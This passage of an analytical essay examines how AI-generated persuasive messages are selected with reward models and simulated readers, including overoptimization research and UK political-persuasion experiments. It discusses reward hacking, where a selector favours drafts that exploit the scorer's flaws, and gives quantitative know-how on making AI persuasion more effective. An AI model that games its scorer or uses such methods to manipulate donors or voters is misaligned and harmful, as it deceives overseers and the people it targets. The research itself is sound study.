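Random error reduces the gain from selection, but in the normal model the chosen draft's average real effect still rises with every added candidate. It can fall if the scorer has a weakness that few drafts trigger. Suppose one draft in 500 contains a phrase that makes the simulated reader agree every time, but drafts with the phrase have only an average effect on real readers. The chance that at least one draft contains the phrase is 3% with 16 drafts and 86% with 1,000, and a draft that contains it always wins. With the campaign's other numbers unchanged, the average gain is 1.4 pp with 16 drafts, 1.6 pp with 100 and only about 0.35 pp with 1,000. If the phrase annoys real readers, the result could be worse than sending a random draft.

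This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in a large experiment at OpenAI. Using human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of replies. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of many replies and scored the chosen replies with the gold model.

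They measured how hard they were selecting by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the chosen replies depart from what the writer would ordinarily produce. For best-of-N selection it is

divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N

If u is the share of all possible replies that score below a given reply, choosing the best of N makes that reply N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies, which equals the expression above. It is 0 for one candidate, 1.8 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

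Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over an unselected reply, and α and β depend on the scorer. The αd part grows roughly like the square root of ln N, much as the gain does in the normal model. The βd² part is the damage from overoptimization, and it grows faster. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, R is 0.80 for 16 candidates, peaks at 0.83 with about 43, and falls to 0.66 for 1,000 and 0.16 for 60,000. The scores that the selecting model gives its own choices keep rising all the while, so a sender who watches only those scores would see no sign of trouble.

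The researchers chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Increasing selection did less damage with larger scorers. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter writer with a six-billion-parameter one made the replies better to begin with, and selection added less. The gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence, so the stronger writer gave no protection against a weak scorer.

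Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed random error could not have produced the decline. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the scorer may learn to reward length, even in answers that are far too long. Choosing from thousands of drafts is much more likely to turn up such an answer than choosing from a few.

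Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied extreme selection in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the scorer's errors have much heavier tails than the real effects, a huge score almost always comes from a huge error, and the average real gain falls to zero. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the real effects, the real gain can keep growing. To see which case was more realistic, they used the Starling reward model to score 16,000 texts from a small Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, they warn that the errors are probably not independent of quality, so the result for light-tailed errors may not apply.

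### Where to stop

Research in 2025 and 2026 has turned to predicting the peak and stopping before it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the true value of the selected reply either moves in one direction as N increases or changes direction exactly once. If so, a sender could find the best N from a few trials, because there would be no second peak at a larger N. The conclusion is safest when the real effect rises and falls at most once as the score increases, since a relation with more turns could produce several peaks. The paper's tuning method also needs examples with both the scorer's scores and the true values, which for persuasion means trying at least some messages on real people.

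Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the turn as a contest between two groups of candidates. Their groups are right and wrong answers, but the same arithmetic can describe drafts that help a charity and pushy drafts that put donors off. Suppose the helpful drafts score 6 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the pushy ones score 5 with a standard deviation of 1.4. With few candidates, a helpful draft usually wins because its group has the higher average. With many, a pushy draft wins because its group has more extreme scores. The two groups' top scores draw level at roughly

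N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

which here is 23.

Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are right. They split the scores into two bell curves and assume that the one with the higher average contains the right answers. That assumption is reasonable for mathematics problems if the scorer is any good. It is riskier for messages to donors, because a simulated donor who gives in to pressure might rate the pushy drafts higher on average.

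Another approach is to choose less greedily. Soft best-of-N picks a draft at random, with better odds for higher scorers, so one freak score is less likely to decide the outcome. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts this caution for each prompt. It goes for the top score when very high scores are rare and chooses more conservatively when many candidates score near the top of the scale. It beat fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, however, softer selection among 75 candidate actions brought only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both safety and getting the task done. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which averaging several scorers reduced the problem without removing it.

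A better scorer raises the whole curve, but training one also has diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that when training data is the limiting factor, the achievable gain grows no faster than σ times the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For their smallest scorer, the square-root-of-a-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more clearly than it supports the exact formula. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to the comparisons to change a third of the verdicts.

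Doubling ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 gains more than going from 16 candidates to 1,000, which is a reason to improve the scorer before writing more drafts. But collecting more of the same data may not be enough to double ρ.

### What remains untested on human readers

None of this work measured changes in what human readers believe or do. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to people, because reward models can resemble one another. A small scorer may make some of the same mistakes as the gold model, where a donor would not. The experiments would then make selection look safer than it is. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

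Nobody has established that the real effects within a set of persuasive drafts follow a bell curve, or that a scorer that ranks sixteen drafts well stays as accurate among the top few of a thousand. Nobody knows, either, how many drafts it takes before choosing from more of them starts to give worse results with real readers. That number could be far larger than a sender would want to pay for.

Testing these assumptions requires many readers. Suppose individual readers' attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 pp. Measuring one draft's effect with a standard error of 1 pp then takes 400 readers, and measuring sixteen takes 6,400. Even if all sixteen drafts worked equally well, their measured effects would differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 pp, so a researcher who used the measured spread as σ would estimate it at about 1 pp when it was actually zero. Comparing the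 best of 16 with the best of 1,000 takes even more readers. If the true difference were 1.2 pp, as in the campaign example, each group would need about 5,000 readers for the difference to be three times its standard error.

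## Studies that check simulated users against real readers

The gain from selection depends on ρ, how accurately the scorer ranks drafts within one set, and measuring ρ requires a comparison with real readers. The charity needs to know whether a simulated donor's scores can identify which of sixteen competent replies to the same message would raise the most money. Much of the research on simulated people tests models on an easier task, predicting which of several very different treatments has the largest effect.

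### Predicting whole experiments

In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a survey experiment, researchers show random groups of people different material and compare their answers. Hewitt's team had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans would after seeing each version, and took the difference between the simulated answers as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 real effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

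The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and measured effects remained high for experiments that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone cannot explain it. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A sender who only needs to rank drafts could still use the predictions, since doubling every predicted effect does not change the order.

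A model can have a correlation of 0.85 across such different treatments and a much lower ρ within one set of drafts. Suppose the real effects of the treatments have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (pp), and each prediction is the real effect plus an independent error. A correlation of 0.85 then implies that the errors have a standard deviation of 3.1 pp. If the same model ranks sixteen drafts with errors of the same size, ρ is 0.31 when the drafts' real effects have a standard deviation of 1 pp, and 0.54 when they have a standard deviation of 2 pp.

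The correlation across treatments is a poor guide to ρ. In an extreme case, a model's predictions depend only on the kind of treatment and not on the wording. If kinds of treatment differ by 5 pp and wordings of the same kind by 1 pp, those predictions correlate at 0.98 with the real effects, yet ρ is zero among drafts of the same kind. Conversely, a model that overrates every emotional appeal by 3 pp makes large errors across treatments but can still rank sixteen emotional appeals perfectly, because the error is the same for all of them.

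Megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions against the same outcome, are closer to the task of choosing among candidate messages. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower than in the main archive, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The interventions in these studies probably still differ from one another more than sixteen replies by one chatbot do.

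*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review of this research, notes an active debate over "what exactly is being predicted". The method is attractive because experiments on real people take considerable time and money, as Bickley, an academic at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote when Nature published the GPT-4 study.

### Thirty messages for one situation

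Liu and colleagues tested the harder kind of prediction in 2023 with GPT-4. They devised eight situations, such as an airline making a statement after a crash, a customer haggling over a vase, and a teenager whose date asks what he thinks of her jacket. For each situation, their program wrote thirty messages and used simulated audiences to choose one. Then 652 people in Britain gave 12,180 ratings of these and other messages, about twenty per message. A rating of 0 meant the message would badly hurt the speaker's goal, 5 meant it would make little difference, and 10 meant it would help a great deal.

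The table compares the chosen message with the average of all thirty. Agreement is the share of pairs in which the simulated audiences preferred the message that people rated higher. The last column gives the difference between the chosen message's rating and the average rating, divided by the standard deviation of the thirty messages' ratings.

| Situation | Agreement | Average message | Chosen message | Difference in standard deviations |
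|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 63% | 6.03 | 7.95 | +2.9 |
| Product launch | 67% | 6.03 | 7.05 | +1.8 |
| Bargaining | 53% | 5.95 | 5.85 | −0.2 |
| Barista and customer | 64% | 4.08 | 5.40 | +0.7 |
| Sharing secrets | 78% | 5.36 | 5.55 | +0.2 |
| Dating profile | 41% | 5.41 | 5.05 | −0.5 |
| White lie on a date | 43% | 6.75 | 6.70 | −0.1 |
| Marriage argument | 65% | 6.18 | 7.80 | +2.1 |
| Mean | 59% | 5.72 | 6.42 | +0.9 |

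The chosen message scored higher than the average message in five situations and slightly lower in bargaining and both dating situations. Selection raised scores by an average of 0.70 points on the ten-point scale.

The paper's main comparison is with messages GPT-4 wrote without the program. The chosen messages averaged 6.44, compared with 5.50 for a direct request to GPT-4 and 5.89 for chain of thought, in which GPT-4 first reasons about the situation. These averages count bargaining twice because they include a rerun of it. Across the eight original situations, the averages are 6.42, 5.60 and 5.88. The program's thirty messages averaged 5.72, only slightly better than a direct request and worse than chain of thought, so most of the program's advantage over a direct request came from choosing among its messages.

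Liu and colleagues did not calculate ρ, but their results allow a rough estimate. The chosen messages were on average 0.86 standard deviations above their sets' averages. A perfect scorer choosing from thirty messages would reach about 2.04, the value of e(30) in the gain formula, so ρ is roughly 0.86/2.04, or 0.42.

This estimate comes from only eight choices, and their results vary so much that the mean of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.44. ρ could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.85. The thirty messages also came from only ten sets of advice, so they were not fully independent. A perfect scorer would therefore gain less than 2.04 standard deviations, which would put the true ρ above 0.42.

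Noise in the human ratings also makes the estimate too low, because it inflates the measured spread. In the product launch, the published standard errors suggest that averages of twenty ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 from chance alone. The measured standard deviation was 0.57, so the messages may have differed much less than they appeared to.

The agreement figures offer a second estimate. If scores and real effects follow a joint normal distribution, then

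agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An agreement of 59% gives a ρ of 0.29. It makes sense that this is lower than 0.42, because the program averaged out some of the errors in single verdicts by adding up each message's results against 29 others.

The quality of the one message chosen in each situation is also a poor guide to how well the simulated audiences score messages. They agreed with people most often in the situation about sharing secrets, yet the message they chose was barely better than average. In the plane crash situation, agreement was 15 percentage points lower, but they chose an excellent message.

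### When the best score goes to a bad idea

The bargaining result comes from one mistake. The simulated audiences liked GPT-4's suggestion that the customer offer to promote the artisan's work on social media in return for a discount, and both the winning message and the winning set of advice included it. People, however, rated messages with the offer 5.56 on average and messages without it 6.20. When the researchers removed the idea and ran the selection again, agreement rose from 53% to 69%, and the chosen message scored 6.60, above the 6.20 average for the remaining messages.

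The researchers knew what to remove only because they had human ratings. Without them, a sender would have sent the offer. The mistake is a small example of overoptimization, because the scorer overrated one of the unorthodox ideas. Human raters also disagreed more about messages with unorthodox advice in seven of the eight situations, so scores may be least reliable for the most original drafts.

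Selection also can't make up for a poor set of drafts. For the barista, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write eighteen more messages based on simple encouragement instead of strategic advice. The new messages had an average rating of 5.84, higher than the 5.40 of the message the program had chosen from its original thirty.

All these ratings are people's guesses about how a message would work in an imagined situation, and nobody actually bought a phone or went on a date. The simulated audiences did worst on dating advice, where a rater's guess might also differ most from what would happen in person.

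### Pairs that differ mainly in wording

Public records can supply thousands of real reactions to similar messages. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.6 million pairs of company tweets. The tweets in each pair came from the same account within 45 days of each other and meant much the same, but had very different numbers of likes. The researchers then tested whether language models could pick the tweet with more likes, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position.

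GPT-4 picked the more popular tweet in 52% to 56% of pairs and GPT-4o in 57% to 62%, depending on the test set and on whether they were given examples first. Singh and colleagues describe most of the models they tested as barely better than chance at this task and much better at writing. When GPT-4o rewrote the less popular tweets, its versions received ratings that imply an 83% chance of beating the originals. But another language model, trained on the tweets and their likes, scored the rewrites, so real readers have not confirmed that the models write better than they judge.

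Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model much smaller than GPT-4, picked the right tweet in 40% to 51% of pairs before it was trained on tweets. After training on three million tweets, different versions of it reached 76% to 81%, including about 77% for companies that were not in the training data. The wording evidently contained information about likes that GPT-4 had not used.

If these pairs were typical of the drafts a sender has to rank, 56% accuracy would correspond to a ρ of about 0.19, and 78% to about 0.77. Choosing the best of sixteen drafts would then gain 0.33σ with the weaker scorer and 1.36σ with the better one. Both gains are probably too high for drafts of similar quality, because the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in likes. Success was also measured in likes, and a funny message can get likes without changing anyone's mind.

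Human experts may not be much better at predicting readers' responses than a simulated reader with a ρ of 0.2 or 0.3. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements that marketers at a large company released over a year, with a total budget of over $10 million. The amount the marketers spent on each advertisement did not correlate significantly with its clicks, its views or its cost per purchase. This is weak evidence about the marketers' judgment, because budgets can reflect other things, such as which product is new.

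Labruna and colleagues tested several scorers on pairs of Reddit replies. The best one, OpenAI's o3 with a small trained network, was right in 64.5% of pairs. No scorer could reach 100%, because each pair records one person's reaction, and she might have been in a better mood when she read the second reply.

The differences in accuracy between topics were not consistent across models and methods. With one method, Google's Gemma 3 was right in 70% of pairs about food and culture but only 59% about economics and politics. With the trained network and o3, accuracy was between 64% and 66% in all four topics. Each topic had only 166 to 234 pairs, so some large differences would appear by chance.

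### How the description of the reader changes the ranking

Changing the description given to a simulated user can change which message wins. Liu and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of Reddit comments from five forums, where one comment in each pair had at least three times as many upvotes as the other. GPT-4 picked the more popular comment in 71% of pairs when it reasoned about the question and in 72% when it played a user of the forum, so playing a user barely improved its accuracy on average.

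They then added that this user was more likely to upvote funny and entertaining comments. Accuracy rose from 60% to 70.5% on a cooking forum but fell from 79% to 62% on a social science forum, whose rules require serious answers with sources. The average over the five forums hardly changed. With 100 pairs per forum, each figure has a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, but the fall on the social science forum is too large to be just noise.

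Describing the audience helps if the description is correct. A charity that describes its donors as sentimental when most of them want to see financial accounts would rank its drafts less accurately than if it had given no description. Liu and colleagues suggest that more detail might improve a simulation, but could also make it less accurate, because a more specific situation is less common and the model has less relevant text to draw on.

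### Focus groups that help write the message

Simulated readers can also be useful before there are any messages to rank. Ashkinaze and colleagues wanted a description of a solar panel company that would appeal to American conservatives. When they asked GPT-4o for one directly, it tended to write about ideology, for example by mentioning that a veteran had founded the company. They then had it play ten conservatives, based on real survey respondents, and say what each would want from such a company. Few of the answers were ideological, and some dealt with practical matters such as rural weather. Finally, they asked the model to turn the answers into a 50-word description.

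Twenty real conservatives each compared fifteen pairs of descriptions, and in 88% of cases they chose the company whose description came from the simulated focus group. In two similar tests with twenty liberals each, participants chose the focus group's text 69% of the time for charter schools and 66% for homeless shelters. The competing text was stronger in those tests because the model had reasoned step by step before writing it.

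The simulated people helped write the text, so none of these figures measures the gain from choosing among candidate messages. For the schools and shelters, three simulated liberals criticised a first proposal, which the model then revised. The tests did not include a revision based on ordinary criticism without simulated people, so revising the proposal may account for part of the improvement regardless of who criticised it.

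### A reader whose beliefs are tracked

Reactions to a conversation are harder to simulate than reactions to a single text, because the simulated reader's opinion should change gradually and for a reason. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) first examines how real opinions change. People discussed a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", with GPT-5 and reported how far they agreed with the claim after each of its messages. The participants fell into two groups of similar size. Agreement changed by only 4 points out of 100 on average in one group, while in the other it changed by 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back.

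The researchers then built a simulated reader with an explicit set of linked beliefs, a Bayesian network. For the claim about social media, one belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into arguments, classifies which beliefs each one supports or undermines, and rates how much each relies on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule then raises or lowers the probability of each belief, depending on the kind of argument this reader responds to. The language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

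One study compared a simulated reader that has a belief network with an ordinary language model playing a person. To test whether either was too easy to persuade, the study used a persuader that repeated the same sentence every turn, either "this proposition is true" or "this proposition is false". The ordinary model moved 7.6 points more in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments, while the reader with the belief network moved 6.9 points less.

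The error can be large. In one case, the ordinary simulated reader began with 3% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the Internet. Its agreement was still 3% after it read four messages from GPT-5 in favour of the claim, but 92% after it was told four times that the claim was true.

A reader like this also changes which persuader looks best. Moore and colleagues tested the repeated sentence and five leading language models of early 2026, in 405 conversations each, on every type of simulated reader. The sentence came second of the six with the ordinary reader, first with a language model that had a description of the belief network in its instructions, and last with the full network. A company that used the ordinary reader to choose between persuaders would rate the repeated sentence above four of the five models. The same fault could favour a draft that repeats its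 claim over one that gives reasons.

The belief network's ranking of the six persuaders is less certain, because real people talked only to GPT-5 and nobody has checked the order against human results. When GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations seemed, the network scored 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary reader 65, but the ratings came from a single language model. In a more direct test, the researchers gave the simulated readers the same starting beliefs as real people and compared their final beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary reader. The researchers call this a pilot signal, and a difference of 0.002 would hardly matter to a sender.

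### Faults that change the order

A fault that adds the same amount to every draft's score does not change the ranking. Many known weaknesses of simulated people are partly of this kind, so simulated users that match human answers poorly can still help choose good drafts. A fault harms the ranking when it raises some drafts' scores more than others, or leaves the scorer unable to distinguish between drafts.

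Excess agreeableness can do both. Suppose a simulated donor says yes 95% of the time to every draft, good or bad. If the program samples ten answers per draft, about 60% of drafts will get ten yeses, so nine or ten of the sixteen will tie for first place and the program will have to choose among them almost at random. Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed informally that their models played survey respondents more faithfully when instructed not to be overly polite. Such an instruction may spread out the scores, but a simulated donor told to be rude could undervalue a courteous draft.

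The opposite fault is a simulated reader whose belief never changes, which also makes it impossible to rank drafts. In one of Moore's examples, a simulated reader's agreement that felons should regain the right to vote rose from 1% to 93% when the persuader argued in favour. When agreement started at 99% and the persuader argued against, it did not change. A campaign for restoring the vote could therefore compare its drafts, though it would need to watch for scores bunching near the top, while a campaign against it might find that none of its drafts had any effect.

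Too little variety among simulated users can lead to the wrong choice when different people prefer different drafts. Suppose 80% of the donors on a charity's list are typical. Draft A raises an extra penny from each typical donor and an extra ten pence from each of the others, while draft B raises an extra two pence from everybody. A raises more on average, at 2.8 pence per donor against 2. But if every simulated donor behaves like the typical one, the panel will score A at 1 penny and B at 2, and the charity will send B.

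Detailed profiles can make a panel's answers more varied. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared profiles built from survey data with a simple instruction to be liberal or conservative. The detailed profiles gave more diverse answers in every comparison using Claude Sonnet and in 95% of those using GPT-4o. But more diverse answers aren't necessarily more accurate, and a panel with the wrong minority opinions could also choose the wrong draft.

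Poor simulation of particular groups is a problem when drafts differ in how they appeal to those groups. According to the 2025 review, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models can predict the results of economic field experiments but have blind spots involving gender, ethnicity or social norms. If all sixteen drafts contain the same neutral request for money, such a blind spot may not affect their ranking. It could affect the ranking if one draft appeals to women as mothers and another to everyone as neighbours. A charity that picks a separate winner for each group relies even more on the simulation of particular groups, which is its weakest part.

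### Adding a few real readers

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 preprint by van Loon and Kanopka, concludes that simulated answers can sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable as a replacement for it. The preprint mainly covers ways to combine simulated and real answers. In one of these, called prediction-powered estimation, a researcher collects simulated answers for a large sample and real answers for a smaller one. The people in the smaller sample have both, so the researcher can measure how far off the simulated answers are on average and correct the large sample's simulated average by that amount.

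The correction removes a constant bias, such as a simulated donor who always gives too much. With plenty of simulated answers and the best weighting, the method reduces the number of real readers needed to 1 − r² times the original number, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across readers of the same draft. A draft that needs 400 real readers without simulation would need 336 if r is 0.4 and 204 if r is 0.7.

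A campaign could also use the simulated scores to choose a shortlist and test only those drafts on people. Testing four drafts instead of sixteen, at 400 readers each, reduces the number of readers needed from 6,400 to 1,600. With a ρ of 0.4, however, a shortlist of four would include the best of the sixteen only about half the time.

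## Experiments with a reward model trained on real attitude change

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of the gain from selection. In this research, a scorer trained on real people's reactions chose replies for other real people. The paper reports three experiments run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part, many of them more than once, for 76,977 participations.

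Each participant saw one position, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then chatted with an AI instructed to persuade them. The chats could last from two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then answered the three questions again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final agreement, in percentage points.

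The first experiment involved no selection. The researchers used its 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model. This model chose each reply from 12 candidates in the second experiment and from 20 in the third. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either the chosen replies or the same writer's ordinary ones, so the difference between the two groups is very close to the gain from selection as defined at the start.

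### What the scorer learned

The researchers made training examples by cutting each conversation into partial ones containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. GPT-4o learned to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. It also learned to predict whether the person gave the latest message a thumbs up, what they wrote next, and how they rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks were meant to keep the model from fitting its examples too closely. A simulated user also predicts a person's next message, so this scorer was partly a simulated user trained on thousands of real users.

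The supplement's description of the training gives no figure for how accurately the model predicted attitude change in new conversations, so its accuracy can only be estimated indirectly from the result. With open-source writers, selection added 2.32 pp per conversation, across about five chosen replies. If the gains from successive replies simply add up, each choice contributed about 0.46 pp. Under the gain formula, the product of ranking accuracy (ρ) and the standard deviation of the twelve candidates' real effects is then 0.46/1.63, or 0.28 pp. The result is equally consistent with a ρ of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, or a ρ of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.35 pp.

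Training data like this is expensive to collect. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid in their later study of expert persuaders, the chats alone would cost about £100,000. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the later study, does not allow researchers to share the transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts marked with persuasion outcomes to train persuasive models.

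### Large gains for some writers, small ones for others

The table shows each writer's persuasive effect with and without selection, compared with the control group. The differences are simple subtractions and have standard errors of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, so a small difference is weak evidence on its own.

| Writer | Candidates per reply | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
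|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp | +3.04 pp |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp | +2.12 pp |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | −0.29 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | −0.15 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | +0.06 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 pp |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 pp |
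| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 pp |

The two Llama models are open-source models from Meta, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They showed a clear gain, averaging 2.32 pp (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) across both sizes and across versions with and without the fine-tuning described below. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 pp to 9 pp, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

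The other writers are commercial models, which the researchers call frontier models, although GPT-3.5 was old by then. In the second experiment, selection changed their average effect by −0.08 pp, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the third, it added 0.80 pp (confidence interval 0.33 to 1.26). Weighting each experiment by its precision gives a gain of 0.63 pp over the 9.8 pp effect without selection.

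Chance explains the better result in the third experiment at least as well as the use of 20 candidates instead of 12 does. Under the gain formula, the extra candidates should raise the gain by only about 15%, and the two estimates are just 1.6 standard errors apart. The mix of models was also different.

In a random half of the conversations, the system had personal information about the participant, including age, party, initial attitude and the reasons given for it. With the open-source models, this information added about 0.9 pp when the reward model chose the replies, but no more than 0.25 pp without selection. The point estimates put the gain from selection at roughly 2.7 pp with the information and 1.9 pp without it. However, the difference between these gains is a little under two standard errors, and the frontier models in the third experiment showed the opposite pattern. Personal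 information may have helped the reward model somewhat, but most of the gain from selection did not depend on it.

### Who needs the large model

According to Hackenburg, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), fine-tuning can make even a very small, publicly available model as persuasive as companies' huge proprietary models. The paper warns that people with little computing power could therefore build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards that developers put on their largest models.

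The result for Llama-3.1-8B supports only part of this. The small model wrote the replies, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o, running on OpenAI's servers, chose which ones to send. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on successful conversations and ran it without GPT-4o choosing its replies, its effect rose only from 5.93 to 6.72 percentage points. A propagandist with a laptop would therefore still need a much larger model, whose owner could refuse to train or run it for that purpose. A large open-source model could perhaps replace GPT-4o, but the experiment did not test one in that role.

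Fine-tuning trains a writer in advance instead of searching for each reply. The researchers first dropped the conversations with their least persuasive models. For each of the two sets of chats in the first experiment, they then predicted every participant's final attitude from the initial attitude, the issue and personal characteristics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final attitude exceeded the prediction by the most. They trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of these. Averaged over both model sizes, fine-tuning added 0.26 pp, not significantly different from zero.

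A likely reason is the optimizer's curse. How far a person's attitude moves depends on many things besides the AI's messages, such as their mood, their attention and how carefully they answer the questions. The top quarter of conversations would therefore include many ordinary ones that happened to go well, and imitating those would teach the writer little. The reward model was trained on the same noisy outcomes, but it could learn which features were associated with success from all the conversations, including the failures.

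The researchers did not train the writer on the replies the reward model chose. Doing so would have shown whether a sender can get most of the 2.32 pp without generating twelve drafts each time.

### Why frontier models gained less

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that frontier models' replies are too similar. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to behave as a good assistant, a stage called post-training. This tends to make its answers more consistent, so the scorer has less variety to choose from among twelve drafts. The Llama models in the experiment had much lighter post-training, in which the researchers trained them on 100,000 general conversations.

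In the third experiment, frontier models gained 0.80 pp over about six chosen replies. The same calculation as before gives a product of ranking accuracy and spread of about 0.07 pp, a quarter of the figure for the Llama models.

The researchers support their explanation with the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for each writer. But this measures how much the drafts differ in score, while the gain depends on how much they differ in their effect on people. A scorer that could not distinguish a good GPT-4.5 reply from a poor one would also give them similar scores. The standard deviation therefore doesn't distinguish drafts that are too similar from a scorer that ranks them poorly. More varied instructions could fix the first problem, while the second would require a better scorer.

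The results for individual models count against one version of the accuracy explanation, that the scorer struggled mainly because it was unfamiliar with a writer's style. If that were true, the scorer should have done best with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which wrote well over half of the training conversations, but that model gained almost nothing in either experiment. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, neither of which appeared in the training data, gained about 1 pp each in the third experiment. However, these differences between models are not much larger than their standard errors.

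A limit on how far people can be persuaded doesn't seem to explain the small gains either. GPT-3.5, the weakest commercial model in the test, started from only 8.4 pp and gained nothing, while the March 2025 GPT-4o started from 11.8 pp and gained about 1 pp. GPT-3.5 had been through a developer's post-training, though, which fits the suggestion that this stage makes replies more uniform.

### Is the result a lower bound?

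The researchers call their estimate "likely a lower bound" on what a reward model can do. They randomly assigned the writer one of eight strategies before each conversation, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence, and all the candidates for a reply followed that strategy. A reward model choosing among more varied candidates, such as a story and a set of statistics, would probably have gained more.

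A sender could get some of that additional gain without a scorer. The instruction to present information was 2.29 pp more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the next-best strategy was 1.37 pp better than the basic one. Appeals to moral values, and a method that begins by drawing out the person's own views, were significantly worse than the basic instruction. A reward model that chose between strategies could get a large gain by picking the informational draft every time, but the sender could get the same gain by always giving the writer that instruction. Choosing between strategies would add to that gain only if different strategies worked best for different people or at different moments in a conversation.

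The open-source models may also gain less in practice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used versions of Llama without Meta's own assistant training so that the models they compared had all been prepared the same way. A campaign would more likely use a model that its developer had already trained as an assistant. If that training makes drafts uniform, such a model should gain less than 2.32 pp, perhaps about as little as the commercial models did.

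### Selection beside other ways to persuade

The experiments measured several other influences on persuasion using the same scale, which makes it possible to judge how much selection matters.

| Change | Difference in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of one 200-word message | +3.60 pp |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp |
| Reward-model selection, open-source writers | +2.32 pp |
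| Instruction to present information instead of a basic one | +2.29 pp |
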